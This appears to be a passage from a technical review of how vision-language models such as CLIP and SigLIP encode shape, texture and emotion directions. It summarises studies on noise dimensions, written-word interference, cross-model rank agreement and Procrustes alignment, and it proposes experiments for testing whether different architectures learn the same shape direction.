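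Lee and colleagues didn't edit shapes, but the equivalent measurement for shape is the cosine between the cube-minus-cone differences from different scenes. Color can still affect the scores along a direction from a crossed set. To measure how much, a researcher can divide the variance of the scores into parts due to shape, hue, pattern and scene. If the direction measures only shape, nearly all the variance will come from shape.

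### Dimensions that hardly vary

A direction may also include dimensions that contain little besides noise. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, averaged the covariance matrices of image and text embeddings and counted the principal components that each had less than about 0.025 percent of the total variance. They found 164 of the 768 dimensions in CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 405 of the 1,024 in SigLIP 2's ViT-L/16, but only 14 of the 512 in CLIP's ViT-B/32.

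Removing these components hardly affected the classification of ImageNet photographs. The share of photographs with the correct class among the model's top five predictions fell from 91.2 to 91.1 percent for ViT-L/14 and from 89.0 to 88.4 percent for the SigLIP 2 model. Removing the same number of components at random lowered it to 89.3 and 83.9 percent, respectively.

Low-variance dimensions matter more for a probe than for a difference of means, because the Fisher discriminant divides the difference in each dimension by that dimension's variance. A chance difference of 0.002 in a dimension with a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 20, while a real difference of 0.1 in a dimension with a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 10. The noise would then dominate the direction but hardly affect the scores of images similar to those used to fit the probe, so a test on such images wouldn't reveal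 the problem.

Whether a dimension counts as noise depends on the images used, though. The pictures that extended furthest into CLIP's noise dimensions were mostly placeholders for missing images. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues computed the image covariance from ImageNet alone, pictures related to Marvel films extended furthest instead. A dimension that hardly varies among photographs could also help separate pentagons from hexagons, so before removing such dimensions, researchers should check whether the rendered shapes become harder to tell apart without them.

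### Writing in the picture

Written words can affect an embedding more than a visible property does. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. They printed ten color words in each of ten ink colors, which gave 90 conflicting images and 10 matching ones. For 87 of the 90 conflicting images, the CLIP image embedding was closer to the text embedding of the written word than to that of the ink color.

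Prompts that described the ink, such as "The text is written in red color", didn't help much. With them, CLIP identified the ink color in 20 percent of the conflicting images and SigLIP 2 in about 6 percent. CLIP does encode ink color, because it picked the right color 78 percent of the time when the letters spelled nonsense such as "GRIV". But when the researchers printed "zarp" and added it to the possible answers, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. The printed letters matched the same letters in the prompt so well that color hardly mattered.

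Large letters on a white background may give the word more influence than the color. When Teker and colleagues generated realistic signs and icons, the word had more influence in some images and the color in others. For example, CLIP matched a green stop sign better with a description of its color than with the word "STOP".

Rendered shapes usually carry no writing, so writing can't affect the direction when researchers compute it, but it could affect the scores they give photographs. A cylindrical tin labeled "stock cubes" might get a high cube score, and a direction computed from words seems especially vulnerable to this. The Stroop experiment used only color words, so its results may not apply to shape. Researchers could test whether printed words affect shape scores by rendering cones with "cube" printed on them, cubes with "cone", and both with an unrelated word.

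### Texture against shape

People usually recognize an object by its overall form, even if its surface is unfamiliar. A cue-conflict test checks whether a model does too, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. For CLIP, the researcher compares the picture with a text for each class. The picture counts toward shape bias if "cat" matches better, and toward texture bias if "elephant" does.

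In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 through 65 epochs of training. The model's texture bias was strong early on, then gradually declined, while its accuracy at classifying small photographs kept rising. Adding noise to the photographs also reduced its accuracy less as training continued. The researchers think the model first relies on texture and local patterns, then develops more abstract representations based on shape.

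This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model. The correlation of −0.74 between texture bias and accuracy over training isn't surprising, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be correlated. Training also changes both encoders, so some of the shift could come from the text embeddings for "cat" and "elephant" rather than from how the image encoder represents shape.

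Shape bias is also a relative measure. Suppose a picture's shape adds 2 points to its match with "cat" and its texture adds 3 to its match with "elephant", so the model labels it "elephant". If texture's contribution falls to 1.5, the label changes to "cat", although the model has become no better at recognizing shapes.

### The same pieces in a new arrangement

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures shape recognition on its own, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A diffusion model generates both pictures together. At each step, it predicts how to remove noise from each arrangement, and the method combines the two predictions.

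Both pictures contain the same local texture, so they differ only in how the pieces are arranged. A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognizes both objects. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed about 1 percent of the time. BagNets, which analyze only small regions of an image, performed near chance, so the edges between the pieces probably don't reveal the object.

SigLIP's ViT-B/16 recognized both objects in 78 percent of pairs. A ViT-B/16 trained on class labels recognized both in only 24 percent, even though the two models had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Training on images with altered textures greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. Across 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so shape bias only roughly indicates how well a model recognizes arrangements.

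Doshi and colleagues also looked at how DINOv2 solves the task. When they let each image patch in the middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. When they blocked these nearby connections and kept the distant ones, the score hardly changed.

SigLIP's high score suggests that its image encoder captures the arrangement of parts, but a particular shape direction may not use that information. A cube has straight edges and a sphere has a curved outline, so a direction could separate them by edges alone. The anagram method can't remove this difference, because no arrangement of straight-edged pieces makes a sphere. An L and a T built from the same four blocks would be a better test. Their edges and corners are nearly the same, so a clear difference in scores would have to come mostly from the arrangement.

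None of these tests involves asking people what they mean by a shape. A researcher could ask people to rank funnels, party hats, traffic cones and pyramids by how much they look like cones, then compare that ranking with the objects' order along the cone direction.

### The synthetic look

Rendered images share an artificial look, which CLIP may also encode. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found evidence of this with paintings. He computed the principal components of the combined CLIP embeddings of human-made and AI-generated paintings, without using the labels, and the two groups were largely separate along the first two components.

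The separation remained in greyscale and when the images were shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, but mostly disappeared at 24 by 24. Simple measures of color and brightness didn't explain it. Saving the files again as PNGs left the embeddings unchanged, but earlier compression could still have had an effect, since a PNG preserves any marks already in the picture. The result at 112 by 112 pixels is better evidence against that explanation. The images of human-made paintings were photographs of physical objects, so part of the difference may come from the photography.

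Asperti could also move a picture a long way along the first component by changing its pixels so slightly that people would hardly notice. A large change in projection score therefore doesn't always come with a visible change, although he found these pixel changes by searching for them.

Asperti points out that the components are specific to this collection of paintings, not properties of CLIP's embedding space in general. The components also don't show that a shape direction computed from rendered images is wrong. An artificial look that affects every shape equally cancels out when the means are subtracted, but one that depends on the shape could change the direction. For example, a perfectly smooth sphere might look more artificial than a cube made of the same material.

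Even a correct direction may need a new threshold for photographs. Suppose rendered cubes score 0.30 and rendered cones −0.10, with the threshold halfway between them at 0.10. If photographs score 0.25 lower, the cubes fall to 0.05 and the cones to −0.35. The old threshold would classify both as cones, but every cube would still score higher than every cone. Researchers should therefore report both how well the direction ranks photographs and how many the old threshold classifies correctly.

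### A test with photographs

The existing evidence on photographs is inconclusive. Pattern directions from FactorAtlas improved searches of clothing photographs, but shape vectors from drawings seldom changed generative models' output about shapes in photographs.

Eppel and colleagues took 130 photographs that suggest a better test. They show objects covered in materials such as sand, spices, paint and wrapping paper, in different places and positions. A network trained on rendered objects matched the shapes in these photographs 94 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for renderings, so information about shape can carry over from renderings to photographs. With CLIP embeddings and the added network, accuracy was 80 percent for both photographs and renderings. The photographs may have been easier, though, because CLIP's original embeddings scored 78 percent on them and 55 percent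 on the most varied renderings.

To test a shape direction, someone could cover wooden cubes and cones in the same materials and photograph every combination of shape and material in the same places. They would compute one direction from the renderings and another from photographs taken in some of the places, then use each to rank the photographs from the remaining places. If the rendered direction does nearly as well as the photographic one, the synthetic look matters little for these shapes. If only the photographic direction works, the rendered one depends too much on the style of its images. If neither works, the encoder may not separate these shapes along a single line in photographs, and more realistic rendering is unlikely to help.

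## Whether different architectures agree

If two separately trained models rank the same chairs in the same order from angular to rounded, that order is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Checking for this agreement is harder than comparing two directions within one model, because each model has its own coordinates. CLIP's ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 dimensions and those of a large SigLIP 2 model have 1,152, so the inner product between their shape directions is undefined.

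Equal sizes wouldn't solve the problem. As Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out, the loss depends only on inner products between images and texts. Multiplying every embedding by the same orthogonal matrix Q leaves these unchanged:

(Qx)·(Qy) = x·y

Two training runs on the same data can reach the same loss but produce embedding spaces that are rotated relative to each other. If the second space is the first rotated by 90 degrees, a shape direction of (0.6, 0.8) in the first becomes (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. The cosine between the two directions is zero, even though the models separate cubes from cones identically. Raw projection scores are also hard to compare across models, since 0.2 may be high in one and ordinary in another.

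One solution is to ignore the coordinates and compare how the models rank the same objects. The other is to estimate the rotation between the two embedding spaces and use it to map a direction from one to the other.

### Ranking the same objects

Spearman's rank correlation needs only each model's scores. For n objects without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between object i's positions in the two rankings. Suppose one model orders five chairs as A, B, C, D, E and another as B, A, C, E, D. Four chairs are one place off, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

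Bux and colleagues used this measure to compare six models on their 4,950 grey objects. The objects come from ten categories: chairs, tables, lamps, sofas, cabinets, bookshelves, bottles, jars, clocks and cars.

| Model | Main design | Dimensions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Vision Transformer | 768 | Softmax loss |
| OpenCLIP | Larger Vision Transformer | 1,024 | Softmax loss, on the public LAION-2B collection |
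| SigLIP 2 | Vision Transformer | 1,152 | Sigmoid loss |
| ALIGN | Convolutional network | 640 | Softmax loss, on the public COYO-700M collection |
| FLAVA | Vision Transformer with layers that combine image and text | 768 | Filling in hidden parts of images and texts |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Vision Transformer feeding a language model | 2,048 | Retrieval |

The directions came from each model's own text embeddings of opposed adjectives. Seven geometric pairs, such as "tall" and "short" or "angular" and "rounded", describe visible form, and 32 affective pairs, such as "elegant" and "messy", describe the impression an object makes. The 20 unrelated pairs described earlier, such as "loud" and "quiet", serve as a baseline. Some affective pairs apply only to certain categories, so there were 348 combinations of category and pair. For each combination, the researchers ranked the objects in all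 six models and averaged the rank correlation over the 15 pairs of models.

Average agreement was 0.44 for geometric pairs, 0.36 for affective pairs and 0.14 for unrelated pairs. A randomly chosen affective pair showed more agreement than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 90 percent of the time. Even 0.44 is modest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, agreement of 0.44 means that two models put two randomly chosen objects in the same order about 65 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for unrelated pairs and 50 percent for guessing.

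These figures depend on subtracting the opposite adjective. When Bux and colleagues used only one adjective from each pair, agreement fell to 0.40 for geometric words and 0.27 for affective ones, but rose to 0.21 for unrelated ones, so the gap between affective and unrelated words shrank from 0.23 to 0.06. Without the subtraction, a component remains on which objects may rank similarly whatever the adjective. Researchers who used single words and left out the unrelated pairs could mistake this similarity for agreement about meaning.

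### Similar models did not agree most

Results for each pair of models are published only for the affective pairs. On these, the rankings from CLIP and OpenCLIP correlated at 0.34, slightly below the average, even though the two models have the same kind of architecture and the same loss. The highest correlation was 0.47, for SigLIP 2 with ALIGN and for SigLIP 2 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

Bux and colleagues treat the models in both pairs as dissimilar. The second pair is a weaker example because Qwen's developers started Qwen3-VL's image encoder from SigLIP 2 weights and then trained it further. SigLIP 2 and ALIGN are a better example because SigLIP 2's image encoder is a Transformer and ALIGN's is a convolutional network, and the two models also differ in loss and training data.

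The rest of the results support the same conclusion. The published correlations average 0.37 for the five pairs that include ALIGN, the only convolutional model, and 0.36 for the ten pairs of models that use Transformers. Individual models differ more, with SigLIP 2 averaging a correlation of 0.41 with the other five models and FLAVA 0.31. Some models may produce noisier rankings, which would lower their agreement with every other model regardless of architecture.

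This is weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because only one of the models, ALIGN, is convolutional. ALIGN was also trained on different data, which could have offset an effect of its architecture.

### Why agreement varies between objects

Agreement depended heavily on which objects the models were ranking. On the three affective pairs that Bux and colleagues used in every category, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. It also varied by word pair. Averaged over categories, agreement was 0.53 for "minimalist" and "ornate" but 0.14 for "natural" and "artificial", no better than for the unrelated pairs. Geometric words didn't always produce higher agreement than affective ones, as the table shows.

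| Category | Geometric pairs | Affective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Bookshelves | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Cabinets | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Jars | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Cars | 0.28 | 0.36 |

To explain these differences, Bux and colleagues asked whether each word direction lies along the ways in which the objects vary. They computed the 20 main principal components u₁ to u₂₀ of the object embeddings in each category, where λₖ is the share of the variance along component k. The alignment of a word direction d is

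A = Σₖ λₖ (d·uₖ)²

Suppose embeddings of chairs varied in only two dimensions, with 90 percent of the variance along the first. A word direction along the first dimension would have an alignment of 0.9, and one along the second would have 0.1.

Across combinations of category and adjective pair, the rank correlation between alignment and agreement was 0.78 for geometric pairs, 0.72 for affective pairs and 0.24 for unrelated pairs. For example, clocks vary a lot in ways that match words such as "tall", so the models order them similarly. Clocks vary less along the affective directions.

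Part of this relationship is almost automatic. If the sum included every component instead of 20, A would equal the variance of the objects' scores along d divided by the total variance of their embeddings. When objects hardly differ along a direction, small errors that differ between models determine their order. Bux and colleagues therefore removed the effect of the spread in scores and corrected for noise. The correlation was still 0.88 for geometric pairs and 0.47 for affective ones. This remaining relationship is hard to interpret because the spread in scores already contains most of what A measures.

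The alignments were tiny. The best affective directions reached about 0.011, compared with 0.0008 for random directions, so they captured roughly 1 percent of the variance among the objects. This weakens another of the study's conclusions, that the affective rankings contain something the geometric words can't explain. The researchers inferred this from the average absolute cosine between affective and geometric directions, which was only 0.06 to 0.11, depending on the model.

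Directions at nearly right angles can still rank objects identically. For example, d₁ = (0.1, 0.995, 0) and d₂ = (0.1, 0, 0.995) have a cosine of 0.01, but they put objects that differ only in their first coordinate in the same order. Finding out whether "elegant" adds anything to "thin" and "simple" therefore requires comparing the rankings themselves, for example by checking whether the models' elegance rankings still agree among objects with similar geometric scores.

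### Correcting for unreliable rankings

The reliability figures given earlier start from the correlation r between two rankings by the same model, each based on four views. A ranking from four views is noisier than one from all eight, so Bux and colleagues adjusted r:

r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.61 between the halves becomes 1.22/1.61, or 0.76, which was the study's average reliability. The correction for agreement between two models then divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

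ρ_corrected = ρ / √(r₁ r₂)

With an observed correlation of 0.36 and a reliability of 0.76 in both models, the corrected correlation is 0.36/√(0.76 × 0.76) = 0.47. The corrected averages in the study were 0.55 for geometric pairs, 0.46 for affective pairs and 0.18 for unrelated pairs. Noise from the choice of views therefore explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it. Categories also still differed widely, with corrected averages from 0.32 to 0.58.

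The correction covers only one source of noise. Every model received the same bare adjectives, and one awkward word could shift the direction in one model more than in another. Repeating the calculation with several synonyms would estimate that noise separately, which is necessary to tell whether low agreement comes from the images or the words.

### Rotating one space onto another

The second way to compare models begins by showing both of them the same reference images. Let each row of X be one image's embedding in the first model and the same row of Y its embedding in the second, after subtracting each model's mean. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the matrix R that minimizes

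‖XR − Y‖²,  with RᵀR = I

The condition allows only rotations and reflections, so R can't improve the match by stretching the space. The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution R = UVᵀ. Multiplying a shape direction from the first model by R expresses it in the second model's coordinates, so its cosine with the second model's shape direction is meaningful.

Generalized Procrustes alignment can align more than two models without choosing one as the standard. It rotates each model's embeddings toward a shared template, replaces the template with the average of the rotated embeddings, and repeats both steps until the result stops changing.

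Gupta and colleagues fitted such maps between models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families using only image embeddings. The same map also brought the two models' text embeddings much closer together, and a map fitted on one dataset worked on others. If such a map aligned two models exactly, the angle between the word direction and the image direction for shape would be the same in both, because rotating two directions together preserves the angle between them. The match is probably looser for individual properties, since the models tested on FactorAtlas differed far more in how well words retrieved patterns than in how well image directions retrieved them.

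A map can also match whole embeddings well but fail on shape, so the shape directions need to be tested separately. If shape accounts for 1 percent of an embedding's squared length, a map could send that part in a completely wrong direction and still give a cosine of 0.99 between the whole embeddings.

### Emotions in three generative models

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for emotions in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They studied three generative vision-language models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The examples came from seven sources: three sets of stories written by different language models, two collections of real faces, and two sets of synthetic images, one of portraits and one of scenes.

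For each model and source, the researchers computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the hidden states for that emotion and subtracting the average over all six emotions. They then removed the main directions in which neutral examples varied. The table shows how closely the vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL matched for AffectNet, one of the collections of real faces, for each way of fitting the map between the models.

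| Data used to fit the map | Average cosine for matching emotions |
|---|---|
| No map | 0.00 |
| Five emotions, tested on the sixth | 0.30 |
| 3,000 ImageNet photographs | 0.47 |
| 3,000 neutral faces | 0.70 |
| All six emotions, tested on the same six | 0.99 |

The last row is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most impressive. When the researchers replaced one model's emotion vectors with random ones, the same procedure still gave 0.87. As with the rotation fitted to eight shape words, a map fitted to so few points can line up almost any two sets. On an emotion left out of the fit, the random vectors scored about zero, while the real ones scored 0.13 to 0.45 across the seven sources.

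The maps fitted on photographs and neutral faces are stronger evidence because Xing and colleagues fitted them without emotion vectors or labels. The map fitted on neutral faces probably did better because those faces resemble the test images. For shape, a researcher could fit one map on ordinary photographs and another on renderings of unrelated objects, then compare how well each map transfers the cube and cone directions.

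The mapped vectors also changed Qwen3-VL's answers. Adding a Ministral-3 vector to its image tokens without a map had almost no selective effect. Mapping the vector first raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.11 with the map from neutral faces and by 3.33 with the map from ImageNet. Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised it by 4.96.

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 produced similar vectors even before any alignment, with cosines of about 0.93 for vectors from the same stories and 0.66 to 0.72 for vectors from the same images. InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3, which may explain why their coordinates are so similar. Agreement between models with a common origin is weak evidence that separate training leads to the same result.

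Xing and colleagues also used generalized Procrustes alignment to average the vectors from all three models and all seven sources. They tested the averages on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, which was not used to compute them. In both versions, the averages corresponded to Gemma-3's own vectors and steered its answers. The researchers fitted the map into Gemma-3's coordinates using its responses to neutral faces and ImageNet photographs, so only the emotion vectors were derived without Gemma-3.

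The arrangement of emotions depended more on the choice of examples than on the choice of model. To compare two sets of six emotions, the researchers computed the 15 distances between emotions in each set and correlated their rankings. With the same examples in different models, the median correlation was 0.95. In one of the collections of real faces, for instance, disgust lay closer to happiness than to anger in all three models. With different examples in the same model, the median correlation was only 0.66. Two researchers who disagree about how a model arranges shapes should therefore check whether they used the same renderings before they attribute the disagreement to the architecture.

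### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

A much broader comparison avoids both words and rotations. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 vision models with 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. Most of the models have no text encoder. The method has three steps:

1. For each model, compute how similar every pair of photographs is. This gives a table of the same size for every model, whatever its number of dimensions.
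2. Approximate each table S by WWᵀ, where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that groups certain photographs, such as pictures of food.
3. Match the columns of every two models one to one, and score each column by its average squared cosine with its partners in the other models, after correcting for chance.

A score of 1 would mean that a dimension reappears perfectly in every model. Scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on the same model gave a typical ceiling of 0.84. So the models share some dimensions, but even the most widely shared ones don't reappear exactly.

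People then looked at the photographs with the highest values on a sample of these dimensions. They found no recognizable pattern in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most shared ones. About 80 percent of the most shared dimensions grouped images at least partly by kind of object or another concept, rather than by appearance alone. This suggests that different models represent what things are more similarly than how they look, which would make a shape direction less likely to be shared.

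That result is more likely with these photographs, however, because they differ mainly in the kind of object they show. When Bux and colleagues compared chairs only with chairs, the kind of object couldn't contribute to the agreement, and geometric words still produced more agreement than affective ones on average. Repeating the analysis with FactorAtlas would show whether models share dimensions for shape when nothing in the pictures ties shape to a familiar object.

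Mahner and colleagues also varied one feature of the models at a time. Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet classification task, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 Transformers, architecture had no statistically significant effect on the average score. The estimate is imprecise, since architecture could account for between 0 and 29 percent of the variance. Among nine models trained on the same captioned photographs, scores did not differ significantly between those that learned from images alone, from images with captions, or from both. Seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data had unusually similar scores.

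These comparisons don't quite answer whether different architectures agree. A model's score is its average match with all the others, so convolutional networks and Transformers could have equal scores even if models agreed mostly with others in their own group. Measuring the matches within and between the two groups separately would answer the question, and this could be done with the dimensions Mahner and colleagues have published for all 162 models.

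### Agreement is not accuracy

Models trained on captioned images from the web may agree because their training data is similar. If captions mention cones mostly in connection with traffic, the word direction for "cone" could include orange in every model. All the models would then give orange objects higher cone scores, and their rankings would agree because of this shared error. The error would show up in a crossed set, where each shape appears in each color, but not in a set of grey objects, where color never changes.

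Gupta and colleagues give a more general theoretical reason to expect models trained on the same data to agree. Up to a constant, the best possible score for an image and a text is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. This score depends on the training data, not the architecture. They proved that two models trained on different collections would still have the same best scores, up to a constant, if both collections came from one distribution and images were selected independently of texts. Keeping only pairs whose image and caption match well would break that independence. Real models only approximate these scores, so architecture could still matter.

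Agreement among models doesn't show that they agree with people. Bux and colleagues collected no human rankings and say their results shouldn't be used as a substitute for them. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. But the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted only 42 percent of the choices on average, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing.

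Low agreement is also easy to misread, because the adjective directions of Bux and colleagues depend on both a model's text encoder and its image encoder. Two models could arrange the chairs identically and still disagree because their embeddings of "angular" point in slightly different directions. Computing the directions from images as well as from words would show whether the disagreement comes from the word embeddings or from how the models arrange the chairs.

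### Isolating the effect of architecture

Comparing published models seldom isolates the effect of architecture. For example, *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) used linear probes to test how well ten encoders represent whether one object is to the left or right of another. A convolutional ConvNeXt version of CLIP scored 0.937, and the others scored 0.650 to 0.816. This doesn't show that convolution caused the higher score, because the others included a ResNet, which is also convolutional, and versions of CLIP also differ in their training data.

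A proper test would require training new models that differ in only one respect. It would use two image encoders of similar size, one convolutional and one a Transformer, and two separate collections of captioned images. Training each encoder on each collection three times, from different random starting points, would give 12 models and 66 pairs to compare. All the models would have the same text encoder design, loss and number of training examples.

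| What the two models share | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Architecture and data | 12 |
| Data only | 18 |
| Architecture only | 18 |
| Neither | 18 |

The first row shows how much two models disagree when only the random start differs. If pairs that share only their data agree just as well, architecture makes little difference to the shape direction. If they agree less, the drop measures the effect of architecture. Comparing the third row with the first measures the effect of the training data in the same way. One architecture might learn less from the same number of examples and produce noisier rankings, so the researchers should report each model's accuracy and correct for the reliability of its rankings.

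The images should come from a crossed set, with directions computed both from words and from images. Ranking cubes and cones together would exaggerate the agreement between models, because two models that separate the shapes perfectly but order the images within each shape at random would still have a rank correlation of about 0.75. Computing the correlation within each shape would be a harder test, as would using the gradual series from cube to sphere suggested earlier.

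Training 12 models is expensive, but a first attempt could use OpenAI's ResNet and Vision Transformer versions of CLIP, which share their training data and loss. Because each version was trained only once, a difference between two of them could come from random initialization rather than architecture. Close agreement on cubes and cones would be easier to interpret, because it would show that a convolutional network and a Transformer can learn nearly the same shape direction from the same data.
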